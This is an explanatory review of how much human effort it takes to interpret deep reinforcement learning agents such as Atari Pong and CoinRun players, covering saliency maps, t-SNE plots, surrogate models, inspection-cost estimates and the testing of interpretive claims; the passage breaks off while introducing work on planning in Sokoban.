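# The human effort of interpreting deep reinforcement learning agents, and ways to reduce it

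## Reinforcement learning agents, their explanations and the meaning of sparsity

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without being told which actions are correct. The program receives a number after each step, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that bring the highest total. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe this as learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to maximize that number. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, communication networks and finance.

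Deep reinforcement learning often produces agents that are good at their task but hard to understand. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining them. Many of the methods leave the last step to a person, who has to look at a picture, chart, video clip or list of rules and work out what it means. How much a person has to look at has become a research problem in its own right. Some researchers working on it describe their aim as "sparsity", a word that already had several other meanings in the field.

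### An agent that plays Pong

Pong, a table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console, is simple enough to illustrate every part of such a program. Two paddles move up and down at the sides of the screen and hit a ball back and forth. In the version researchers use, documented in Farama's *Pong*, the learning program, or *agent*, controls the right paddle and the game's own code controls the left. The ball, the opposing paddle and the score are part of the agent's *environment*.

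At each step the agent receives a *state*, the information it has about the situation. The raw screen is 210 by 160 coloured pixels, but one still image does not show which way the ball is moving. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) therefore shrank each image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked the last four, so each state consists of 28,224 numbers. The agent then chooses an *action*. The software offers six joystick settings, but only moving the paddle up or down affects play. The screen refreshes 60 times a second and the current version of the software holds each action for four frames, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second, or 4,500 in five minutes.

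After each action, the agent receives a *reward* of +1 if the ball gets past the opponent, −1 if it gets past the agent, and 0 otherwise. The game ends when one side has 21 points, as it does in the simplified Pong in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each state. The rule can be fixed (always move up in this state) or give each action a probability (move up nine times in ten). The policy determines how the agent behaves, so a person who could hold all of it in mind would need no further explanation of the agent's behaviour. A *trajectory* is a run of consecutive states and the actions taken in them, such as one rally or the ten seconds before a lost point.

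Rewards alone are a poor guide to action, because the paddle movement that wins a point may come long before the point does. The agent therefore needs estimates of what is still to come. The usual quantity is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, a point received 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point received now. The *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The *state value*, V(s), is the return it expects if it follows its policy from state s onward. V(s) is the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, V(s) equals that Q-value.

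A trained Pong agent illustrates the difference between the two. While the ball is approaching but still some way off, every action has a Q-value of about 0.7, because the agent will probably win the point and has time to correct a wrong move. A moment later, the Q-value of "up" is still high, but that of "down" has dropped to −0.9, because moving down now means missing the ball. The state value has hardly changed between the two moments, but the choice of action now matters much more.

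### What "deep" adds

For a very small game, a program could keep its Q-values in a table with one row per state. A table is impractical for Pong because each of the 28,224 numbers in a state can take many values, so the agent will hardly ever meet exactly the same state twice. The agent instead uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable weights. "Deep" means that the network has several layers. The network of Mnih and colleagues has two layers that scan small patches of the image, a third with 256 units, and an output layer that gives one Q-value for each action. For a game with six actions, these layer sizes imply roughly 680,000 weights.

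Training adjusts the weights a little at a time. The program stores each step of play as a record of state, action, reward and next state, keeps the latest million records, and draws small random batches from them. For each record in a batch, it moves its estimate Q(s, a) closer to r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a second family of algorithms, which adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their Q-values. An explanation method that relies on Q-values may not work for agents trained this way.

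Deep reinforcement learning removes the need to decide in advance what matters on the screen. Most earlier successes relied on features that people designed by hand, such as the height of the ball relative to the paddle in Pong.

Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games until 2013, when a simple network learned Atari games from the pixels alone. Such a network is harder to understand than a program that uses hand-made features, because a person can read each feature's name and the weight the program gives it, while the 256 units in the last hidden layer of a Pong network have no names.

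### Local and global explanations

In this report, an explanation is something a person reads to predict what an agent will do or to judge whether to rely on it. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a driver who needs an explanation to anticipate when an autonomous car will hand back control, and a clinician who needs one to decide whether a recommended treatment fits a patient's preferences.

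Tying explanations to prediction lets researchers test them. *ConSim* (2025) uses a three-phase procedure. A person, or a language model standing in for one, first reads a description of the task and a general explanation of the model, then sees examples with the model's outputs, and finally guesses the outputs for new examples. The score is the share of correct guesses. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes guessing a model's output on a given input from guessing how the output would change if someone altered the input. In Pong, the easier task would be to predict from a frozen screen whether the agent's paddle will go up or down. The harder task would be to predict what the agent would have done if the opposing paddle had been somewhere else.

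An explanation can also be easy to read and wrong. *Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the agent computes or does. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* about fluent verbal accounts of an agent's actions in particular, when these are not grounded in how the agent decides, because they may increase people's trust without justifying it.

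A *local* explanation concerns one decision in one state, such as why the paddle moved up at a given moment. A *global* explanation concerns the whole policy, and might be a few clips that represent the agent's play. Huber and colleagues point out that local explanations give no information about behaviour in other situations, and that clips do not show what information the agent used. Saulières adds an intermediate kind, which explains one sequence of play.

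Three forms of explanation come up constantly in this literature.

A *saliency map* is a picture that marks the parts of an input that most affect the network's output. One way to make one is to blur a small patch of the screen, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this for each patch.

A *t-SNE plot* is a scatter plot in which each dot is a state, and states that the network responds to similarly tend to lie close together. The viewer has to work out what the states in a cluster have in common, and Cheng and colleagues note that people without a background in machine learning may learn very little from such clusters.

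A *surrogate model* is a simpler model, often a decision tree, that researchers train to imitate the agent so that a person can read it instead. The person's understanding of the surrogate may not apply to the agent where fidelity is low.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained Pong agents that scored well and whose saliency maps suggested sensible reasons for their moves. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, roughly what a human player would watch. But when the researchers made the opposing paddle invisible while leaving it in play, the agents failed even to catch the ball. The game's code makes the opposing paddle follow the ball up and down, so its height is a good stand-in for the ball's height, and the agents had learned to steer by it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep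 Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, conclude that such maps identify the decisive areas of the screen but not the reasoning that connects them to the action.

People can misunderstand an agent because they read too little or because they read the wrong kind of evidence. Here, a thousand more maps from ordinary play would probably have left the same impression as the first, because the opposing paddle always tracks the ball there. Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut by using a different kind of agent, whose decisions pass through named quantities such as the distance between two objects.

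### Five things called sparse

"Sparse" means that there is little of something, and writers on reinforcement learning apply the word to at least five different things.

| What there is little of | Where it is scarce | In Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations to read | In the person's workload | Twenty clips in place of a whole game |
| Features per explanation | In a single explanation | Ball height and paddle height, nothing else |
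| Rules or nodes | In a model that a person reads | A decision tree with ten branching points |
| Active units or connections | Inside the network | A handful of the 256 units respond to a given state |
| Rewards | In the game | At most 41 scored points in thousands of frames |

The subject here is the first of these, which Dao and Lee (2020) named *sparsity of analysis* in *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*. The other four can help with it, but none guarantees it.

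*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) describes networks whose final decision draws on far fewer internal features than usual. This shortens the explanation of each decision but does not reduce the number of decisions.

Small models are closer to the goal, since one short decision tree can replace thousands of separate explanations. But Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, caution against equating sparsity with interpretability. A sparse model is usually easier to understand when the data are tables of meaningful variables, such as age or number of past strokes, but generally not when they are images. They ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Pong's input is an image, so a reader would learn almost nothing about how the agent plays from a ten-node tree that tested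 the brightness of single pixels.

Sparsity inside the network has a similar limit. According to *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), researchers can sometimes remove nearly 99 per cent of a network's weights with little or no loss of performance. This makes the relationships between the remaining units much simpler to analyse, but it does not necessarily make the individual units easier to interpret.

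Sparse rewards are a different matter. When Mnih and colleagues describe the reward signal as "frequently sparse, noisy and delayed", they are describing a problem for the learning program, which gets little feedback on most of its actions. The remedies are different too. Delfosse and colleagues, for example, add rewards for keeping the paddle close to the ball. This helps the agent learn but does not by itself reduce what a person has to read.

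Suppose a method explains each decision of a Pong agent by naming the five features that influenced it most. Each explanation is sparse, but a researcher who applies the method to 50,000 decisions, a little under an hour of play, has 250,000 feature entries to go through. Conversely, a single surrogate tree with 10,000 nodes is only one explanation, but reading it could take days.

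## The argument that human inspection does not scale

Dao and Lee named sparsity of analysis in a 2020 survey of neural networks in general, which mentions reinforcement learning only as an occasional example. They point out that existing methods explain individual samples or produce many separate visualizations, so a problem with many samples calls for "a tremendous amount of observations and human effort". For example, to check the reasoning behind a classifier's answers, a person has to go through saliency maps for many different inputs, and even more if inputs from outside the dataset matter. Dao and Lee want a method that picks out a small, meaningful part of the data to interpret, though they say someone would still have to work out how samples from different parts relate to one another.

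Larger networks also take more work to inspect. ResNet50, an image classifier that Dao and Lee use as an illustration, has 50 layers of 64 to 2,048 units each. A researcher who wanted a picture of what each unit responds to would have at least 3,200 pictures to look at.

Dao and Lee describe three methods as "hard to scale" in their survey's summary table, for different reasons. Linear approximation explains a single prediction by fitting a simple weighted sum to the network's behaviour around that input. It takes a lot of computing time because it has to run the network on many altered copies of the input. Decision trees that imitate deep networks grow large, which takes more time and memory and also makes them harder to follow. Extracted rules are the only case where the difficulty is clearly the reader's, because complex rules are hard to keep track of.

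Computing time is the easier problem to solve, because a laboratory can run many explanations at once on separate machines. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method of linear approximation, and reported that explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. The complaint about methods that imitate a model has lasted longer. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats that such methods struggle to scale when they have to cover all of a complex model.

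Dao's doctoral dissertation, *Snapshot-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), repeats the survey's passage almost word for word and applies the argument to agents. It adds that researchers mostly interpret agents with decision trees, which become complicated when there are many possible states, or with pictures, which take "tremendous human effort" to analyse. Dao's first remedy, a program that stores important moments during training, still left 764 moments to examine for Pong and 993 for Ms. Pacman, which Dao considered too many.

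Neither text sets the argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. An explanation method explains one sample at a time.
2. The number of samples a person must read grows with the size of the problem.
3. A person's reading time is limited.
4. So on a large enough problem nobody can read enough to know how the model behaves, unless a smaller number of items would do.

The "unless" condition matters most in practice, because better selection can help only if a small set of explanations would tell a person nearly as much as the full set. Dao and Lee see the task as finding such a set. If none exists, people need another kind of explanation.

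### Where the idea of a review budget came from

The premise about limited time is older than the survey. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues represented a person's "time/patience" by a budget B, the number of explanations that person is willing to look at. LIME then selected B examples to show, favouring sets that together covered the most important features. A separate limit, K, capped the number of features in each explanation. In one experiment people saw six explanations of six words each, and in another they saw ten explanations of ten words each. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention earlier tools, such as ModelTracker, that helped people choose for themselves which examples to inspect.

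Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, applied an inspection budget to agents. Their program picks up to k clips in which the agent's choice of action matters most. They justify the limit by saying that people cannot feasibly review an agent's behaviour in every possible state. They rejected playing long recordings because viewers might give up early or stop paying attention and so miss important states. In their experiments, k was five and each clip showed 40 consecutive states.

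*Agent Strategy Summarization*, a 2018 position paper by Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, made the case more broadly. A self-driving car bases its decisions on speed, weather, road conditions and the readings of many sensors, and even an experienced driver will never have considered many of the possible combinations, such as one in which a tyre explodes on the car in front. The paper calls for summaries that cover the states users are likely to care about but are short enough to review without too much effort. By 2019 a fixed budget for the length of a summary had become a routine setting. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019) modified an existing selection algorithm to always meet such a budget, either by stopping it after k states or by adding random trajectories if it finished early.

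In all this work, the researchers set the budget themselves. Budgets of five, six and ten are reasonable for a short experimental session, but they are not estimates of how much a person can read.

A budget is different from sparsity of analysis. With a budget, the number of items is fixed and the aim is to make them as informative as possible. Dao and Lee want the number itself to be as small as possible, which makes sense only if there is some standard for when a person has seen enough. Any five clips satisfy a budget of five, but whether they are sufficient depends on what the person needs to know, and the survey does not provide a test for that.

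### Counting the hours

"Tremendous" is not a quantity, but a rough estimate is easy to make. Call the human time that an explanation method needs its *inspection cost*:

inspection cost = items to read × minutes per item × number of repetitions

This simple calculation is not an established measure in the field, but it allows thousands of quick saliency maps and one slow surrogate tree to be compared on the same scale.

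An Atari agent that makes 15 decisions a second makes 54,000 in an hour of play. If a program draws a saliency map for every decision and a person spends ten seconds studying each map, that person needs 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to get through the explanations for one hour of play.

Ten seconds is an assumption, and the true time may well be longer. In one experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people read ten short explanations of a text classifier's decisions and marked the words the classifier should ignore. This took 3.6 minutes on average, or about 22 seconds per explanation. The table shows how the total changes with each factor.

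| What the person reads | Items | Seconds per item | Repetitions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision in an hour of play | 54,000 | 10 | 1 | 150 |
| The same, more slowly | 54,000 | 22 | 1 | 330 |
| The same, at four stages of training | 54,000 | 10 | 4 | 600 |
| One decision in every hundred | 540 | 10 | 1 | 1.5 |

As the last row shows, a person who reads one map in a hundred will finish in a morning, so the 150 hours alone do not show that inspection fails. Showing that requires evidence that the 540 maps in the sample leave out something the person needed. They might, since they are almost seven seconds of play apart and an agent can win or lose a point in between, but the total number of decisions does not establish whether they do.

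The formula also assumes that readers never tire or forget. Someone who spent a month studying saliency maps would not remember 54,000 explanations. Amir and colleagues cite research showing that people's mental models of the systems they use tend to be incomplete and unstable, and that people are not good at using these models to predict what a system will do.

### What is different about agents

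Dao and Lee's argument applies to any large network, but several features of reinforcement learning push the cost up further.

The states an agent meets depend on its own actions, unlike photographs, which stay the same whichever network classifies them. Dao trained an agent to cross an eight-by-eight maze, always starting from the top left corner. The agent learned the best route from there but took a worse one when Dao started it elsewhere. Explanations of its usual runs would have included few, if any, of the squares where it chose badly. Dao and Lee mention that samples from outside the dataset make a hard job harder, but for agents there may be no fixed dataset.

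A person inspecting a reinforcement learning agent also usually has no list of correct actions to check it against. With an image classifier, the person can start with the images it mislabelled. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that reinforcement learning lacks labelled pairs of inputs and correct outputs. A lost point in Pong shows that something went wrong in the preceding seconds, but not which of the many small movements was to blame, so the person has no obvious place to start.

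An agent's actions also have delayed consequences, which limits how much an explanation of one decision can convey. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) state a premise about agents that is close to Dao and Lee's. They write that an agent commonly takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so researchers who examine it action by action would have hundreds of explanations to review and might still struggle to see the larger rationale.

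Towers and colleagues have some evidence for this last point. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different rewards. One learned to eat dots, another to hunt ghosts, a third to survive and the fourth to lose a life as fast as possible. A hundred people then read explanations of single moments of play and guessed which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guesses would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

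Two of the explanation methods covered only the agent's next action. People got 22.5 per cent right with a saliency map and 28.7 per cent with a sentence describing the action. The other two methods covered a longer period ahead. People got 34.9 per cent right with a summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, and 53 per cent with a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. The methods also differ in medium, so the time span may not explain the whole gap. Still, people seem to need items longer than a single decision to understand what an agent is trying to achieve. When items are longer, there are fewer of them, and each takes more minutes to inspect.

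Finally, the policy changes while the agent learns. Dao complains that most methods assume training is over, so they cannot show how the agent came to behave as it does. For example, Dao recorded how one Pong agent changed during training. After 300,000 training steps, the stored moments with the most influence on the agent's estimates were ones that led straight to a lost point. By 1.5 million steps the agent could return the ball, but it moved correctly only when the ball was close. By 1.9 million it was also positioning itself while the ball was still far away. A person who had studied the agent at 1.5 million steps would have been wrong about the finished one.

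Reading the full set of maps at four such stages would take 600 hours. The repetition may continue after the product ships, because an agent that keeps learning needs new explanations for as long as it is in use. Dao notes that the usual assumption of an unchanging environment rarely holds in robotics, finance or recommendation systems, where agents may have to keep learning.

### How well the premises hold

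Saliency maps and LIME's individual explanations cover one sample at a time, but not every method does. A t-SNE plot shows thousands of states at once, and a surrogate tree stands for the whole policy. Dao and Lee know this, since their table includes trees. The problem with a tree is that the single item becomes too big, so the argument needs a second version in which the time per item grows instead of the number of items. Ribeiro and colleagues explain why people cannot simply switch to global explanations. An explanation can be accurate around one input without being accurate elsewhere, and for complex models they regard finding one that is both accurate everywhere and readable as an unsolved problem.

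The premise that bigger problems need more samples is the weakest as it stands. An agent that plays for ten hours makes ten times as many decisions as one that plays for an hour, but it may not do ten times as many different things. Neighbouring states in Pong are a fifteenth of a second apart and look almost alike, and Dao observes that the trained agent repeatedly beats its opponent with the same strategy.

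Dao's later experiments suggest how much repetition there can be. An agent learned five versions of a simple catching game in turn, and then five versions of Flappy Bird. The program that stores important moments kept roughly 3 to 6 per cent of the 25,000 samples from each version, and the number of stored samples levelled off as similar versions followed one another. If the same share held for an hour of Atari, a person would have 1,620 to 3,240 maps to read, which would take four and a half to nine hours. That is far less than 150 hours, but still a lot for one agent. The program also selects moments that are useful for estimating future rewards, and a person might need others.

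Random sampling weakens the premise further, because the time needed to find a fault depends on how rare the fault is and hardly at all on how many decisions the agent has made. If a fault affects one decision in every hundred, someone who reads 300 decisions chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of coming across it at least once, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. This takes 50 minutes, whether the agent has made 54,000 decisions or 54 million. For a fault that affects one decision in 10,000, the same chance requires reading about 30,000 decisions, which takes about 83 hours.

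Large problems probably contain more rare situations. A self-driving car encounters more kinds of unexpected event than a Pong agent does, and a small random sample is likely to leave out cases such as a child running into the road after a ball. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form, in which the amount a person has to inspect grows with the number of situations where the agent behaves differently and with the rarity of the important ones. The person also has to recognise a fault on seeing it, which can be difficult, since the maps of the Pong agents that steered by their opponent's paddle looked sensible.

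**Limited time.** People's time is limited, but whether inspection is worth that time depends on what it achieves. If a company plans to install one fixed policy in thousands of vehicles, a month of a specialist's work is a small, one-time expense. The 150 hours become prohibitive when the agent is cheap, when it changes every week, or when the reader is a user rather than an employee. A team can also divide the maps so that ten people spend 15 hours each, but they then have to combine what they saw. That again requires relating samples from different subsets, a problem Dao and Lee left for later work.

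Reading only a few explanations can also be enough to improve a model considerably. In the word-marking experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues began with a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, partly by using irrelevant words such as "Posting". Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words to remove. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, showed each new version to five more people, and then repeated both steps. Each chain of three readers spent just under 11 minutes in total. The resulting classifiers did much better on web pages from outside the original data.

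Thirty explanations were enough here for readers who were not experts in machine learning. But their task was easier than reading Pong maps, because "Posting" is obviously irrelevant to religion, while a bright patch over a paddle is not obviously wrong.

The conclusion matters only to people who want to understand the model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model. A doctor who wants to know why a program predicted flu in one patient needs one explanation, perhaps a list of three symptoms, however many other patients the program has assessed. Amir and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining a decision after the event from describing in advance what an agent is likely to do.

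Even a single case can involve many of an agent's decisions. An engineer who wants to know why a Pong agent lost a point may have to go back ten seconds, which means reading maps for 150 decisions. At ten seconds per map, this takes 25 minutes, which is tedious but possible. The argument is strongest for someone who has to approve an agent before use or choose between two agents, because they must judge how an agent will act in situations that have not come up yet.

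### Whether anyone has measured the effort

Dao and Lee say the effort is tremendous but cite no measurement of it. In the dissertation, Dao counts the moments that each version of the program stores and treats a lower count as less work for a person, but doesn't time anyone. The inference is sensible, though storing fewer moments may not save time if each one takes longer to understand.

Other researchers have timed people on single questions. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists response time as one way to measure how complex an explanation is. In the experiments for *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), participants predicted an agent's action, and response time was the main measure. The researchers subtracted each participant's average from their times, which is a good way to compare how slow explanations are to use but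 doesn't give the total time needed to understand an agent. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend recording time but warn that it is very noisy.

User studies are fairly uncommon in explainable reinforcement learning. Towers and colleagues cite a count by Milani and colleagues, who found them in only 16 of 74 papers. One reason is the effort they require. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of automatic tests for explanation methods, does without human judges partly because human evaluation takes additional time and staff. These demands also help explain why there are so few figures on how much effort it takes people to read explanations.

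The Ms. Pacman study comes closest to a usable figure for minutes per item, the middle term of the inspection effort. The median participant took 14 minutes and 8 seconds to finish a survey with 16 questions about the agents' goals. That is 53 seconds per question, but the total includes the instructions, comprehension checks and ratings, so participants spent less time than that on each explanation. None of these studies measured how many items a person has to read before they can say how an agent behaves in general, so the 150 hours remain an illustration.

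Towers and colleagues also found that participants who spent longer on the questions were somewhat more accurate. The correlation was 0.325, so time accounted for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between people. For three of the four kinds of explanation, including saliency maps, right and wrong answers took about equally long. Correct answers tended to take longer only with the fourth kind, a sentence describing the next action, perhaps because those participants were working out how the action might serve each goal. Each person saw only four saliency maps, so we cannot tell from the study what someone would learn from several hundred.

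## What common methods ask of their readers

Published analyses of agents give some idea of the effort interpretation takes, because they describe what researchers looked at, prepared by hand and learned. The work ranges from watching videos of saliency maps to going through a network one channel at a time.

### Watching and sorting what an agent does

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that play Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Their program picks a point on the screen and mixes in a blurred copy of the image around it:

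I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A

Here I is the original image, A is the blurred copy, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 further away. If the point lies on the ball, the ball becomes a smudge and the network has less exact information about its position. The program then runs the network on both images and compares the raw scores it gives to the actions. The saliency of the point is half the sum of the squared differences:

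S = ½ Σ (score on I − score on I′)²

Suppose a Pong network scores "up" at 2 and "down" at 0.5, and blurring the ball changes these to 1 and 1.5. Each score has moved by 1, and the saliency is half the sum of the squared changes, ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. If blurring an empty corner moves only one score, by 0.1, the saliency there is 0.005. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80-by-80 image, so each map requires 256 altered images. A second map shows which areas affect the agent's estimate of the state value.

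Once the saliency maps have been generated, a person still has to interpret them. Greydanus and colleagues made videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long, and noted the strategies that stood out. Studying all 6,000 maps for ten seconds each would take almost 17 hours, while watching them at 15 frames a second takes less than seven minutes. Video makes it bearable to view many maps, but the viewer sees each one only for an instant and has to decide where to pause and look closely.

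The maps changed the researchers' explanation of how their agent played Pong. The agent won more than 95 per cent of its games, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching ordinary video, the researchers had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the maps showed that while the ball was approaching, little except the position of the agent's own paddle affected its choice. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because this opponent is completely predictable.

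The maps do not fully support that conclusion. The network has a memory of earlier frames, and the program blurs only the current one. A low score for the ball therefore means only that the agent did not need the ball in the current frame. The agent may still have been using information about the ball's path from earlier frames.

The maps worked best in a test where the researchers knew the answer in advance, which an inspector looking for an unknown fault would not. The researchers added pixels to the top of the screen that gave away an expert's next move, and trained some agents with these hints and others with random pixels in the same place. They could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. They also tried the maps on students, with some success.

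The agents played Ms. Pacman badly, and finding the fault also took knowledge of the game. The maps suggested that several partly trained agents were following the empty corridors behind them and ignoring the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards. They found that an agent received zero when a ghost caught it, so it had no direct penalty to learn from.

Unlike saliency maps, t-SNE plots can show which of an agent's thousands of situations resemble one another. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) made such plots for a deep Q-network agent in *Graying the black box*. For each game, they plotted 120,000 states, using the 512 numbers that the network's last hidden layer produced for each state. The last of the five steps in their method is "Analyze manually".

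The dots have no labels, so Zahavy and colleagues wrote code to extract features from each game and coloured the dots by them. For Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, the features included the positions of the ball and paddle, the number of missing bricks and whether there was a tunnel through the wall. Seaquest, a submarine game, required a new set, including the oxygen level and the number of divers on board, and Pacman required a third. Zahavy and colleagues call such features very powerful but acknowledge that they require manual work. Colouring can also reveal only patterns that depend on features somebody thought to extract.

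A viewer could click on a dot to see its frame and saliency map, then step forwards or backwards through the game. The researchers used this tool to divide the Breakout plot into nine groups of states and work out how the agent moved between them. The agent first dug a tunnel on the left side of the wall, then kept the ball above the bricks for as long as possible. One group contained only states in which a bug let the ball through an unfinished tunnel.

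The Seaquest plot helped explain why the agent scored only about 5,000 points, where human experts score about 100,000. Players earn large rewards by collecting six divers and bringing them to the surface. The agent never collected more than two, and its value estimates did not rise when a diver was available. In Pacman, the agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order and at very specific times. The researchers got these findings about whole policies from one plot per game, but each plot took a good deal of preparation and exploration.

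### Naming what a network detects

Another way to shorten the reading is to group a network's internal signals into a few named objects. Researchers tried this in 2020 with an agent for CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The game generates a new level each time. The agent sees one 64 by 64 pixel image and has no memory.

Their method, *attribution*, divides the agent's value estimate among the units of a hidden layer. It sets all the layer's activations to zero, raises them gradually to their actual values and adds up how much each unit changes the estimate during the increase. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with all activations at zero. In CoinRun, a coin usually makes a positive contribution and a buzzsaw a negative one.

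The layer has 32 channels, each of which responds to some pattern anywhere in the image. An algorithm combined these into a handful of groups. The researchers looked at the image patches that activated each group most and gave the group a label such as "coin" or "enemy moving left". The interface showed a recording of play with each object's contribution in its own colour, so a viewer had only a few named things to follow.

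This required choices that users of the interface never see. The researchers picked the third of the network's five image-processing layers because they found the others much harder to interpret. They had also reduced the number of these layers from twelve to five, which concentrated object detection in one place.

The agent failed about one level in 200. The researchers stepped through some of these failures and could usually see why they happened. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory of the buzzsaw and moved too far to the right. The researchers also found that the network sometimes responded to things that were not there. In one case, its estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin.

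The researchers then checked their labels by editing the network. They removed the signal they had labelled "buzzsaw obstacle" and ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while losses to enemies hardly changed. If the label had been wrong, the edit would probably have had some other effect. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it lost 32.2 per cent of levels to them, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

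The analysis depended on training with many different levels. Two researchers rated the features of 14 networks trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels. On average, they considered 20 per cent of features interpretable in the networks trained on the fewest levels and 84 per cent in those trained on the most. They found the rating tedious and stopped once the trend seemed clear. They sometimes disagreed. For one network trained on 100 levels, one considered 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. A second reader may therefore be necessary, which doubles the hours of work.

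### Testing what a map suggests

The CoinRun researchers tested their reading of the network, but such tests were rare. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of these claims explained what an agent had learned, and only three came with additional experimental evidence.

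Some claims in the survey were impossible to test as worded. For example, Zahavy and colleagues claimed that their Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Someone could count how often the agent shoots at divers, but Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what could disprove a misunderstanding.

Atrey and colleagues propose stating each claim based on a saliency map in three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the game and see whether the maps and behaviour change as the claim predicts. Blurring pixels is unsuitable for this test because it creates images that the game could never produce. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can directly set the position of every object. They trained their own agents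 and tested three claims based on the maps.

In Breakout, the maps highlighted the area around a tunnel in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks are moved sideways. But the highlight grew fainter when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended at least partly on where the tunnel was on the screen.

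In saliency maps of an agent playing the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorized route. The researchers changed the score display in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers, and ran 50 samples. The changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, yet the saliency over the score stayed close to its original pattern. The agent's play did depend on the score in some way, but the maps gave almost no indication of how much harm each change would do.

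To the researchers, enemies in Amidar looked more salient as they approached the player. But measurements from 1,000 frames showed at most a weak relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but cannot establish an explanation. Their experiments show that a plausible reading of a map can be wrong, as it was with the Pong agents that used their opponent's paddle to decide how to move. The experiments do not refute what other researchers wrote about other agents.

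Testing adds considerable work. For every idea, someone has to turn an impression into a prediction, find or build a game with editable states, choose changes that affect only the right thing, run enough episodes and analyse the results. These steps take just as long even if the map itself can be read in ten seconds. If each test took one person a day, the 43 untested claims in the survey would take about two working months. Some ideas fail sooner, as the one about enemies did when the researchers measured distances in ordinary play. A different agent may have learned something else, so a claim about it needs its own test.

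### The case for slow expert work

If maps need experiments to support them, researchers might do better to study the network's computation directly. The most thorough attempts have used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Researchers had suspected that a type of network called DRC plans its moves in this game, although nobody had built in a planning procedure or a model of the game's rules. They suspected this partly because the network solved more levels when given extra computing steps before moving. But watching it play more games could not have shown whether it was planning, because some other learned trick might produce the same improvement.

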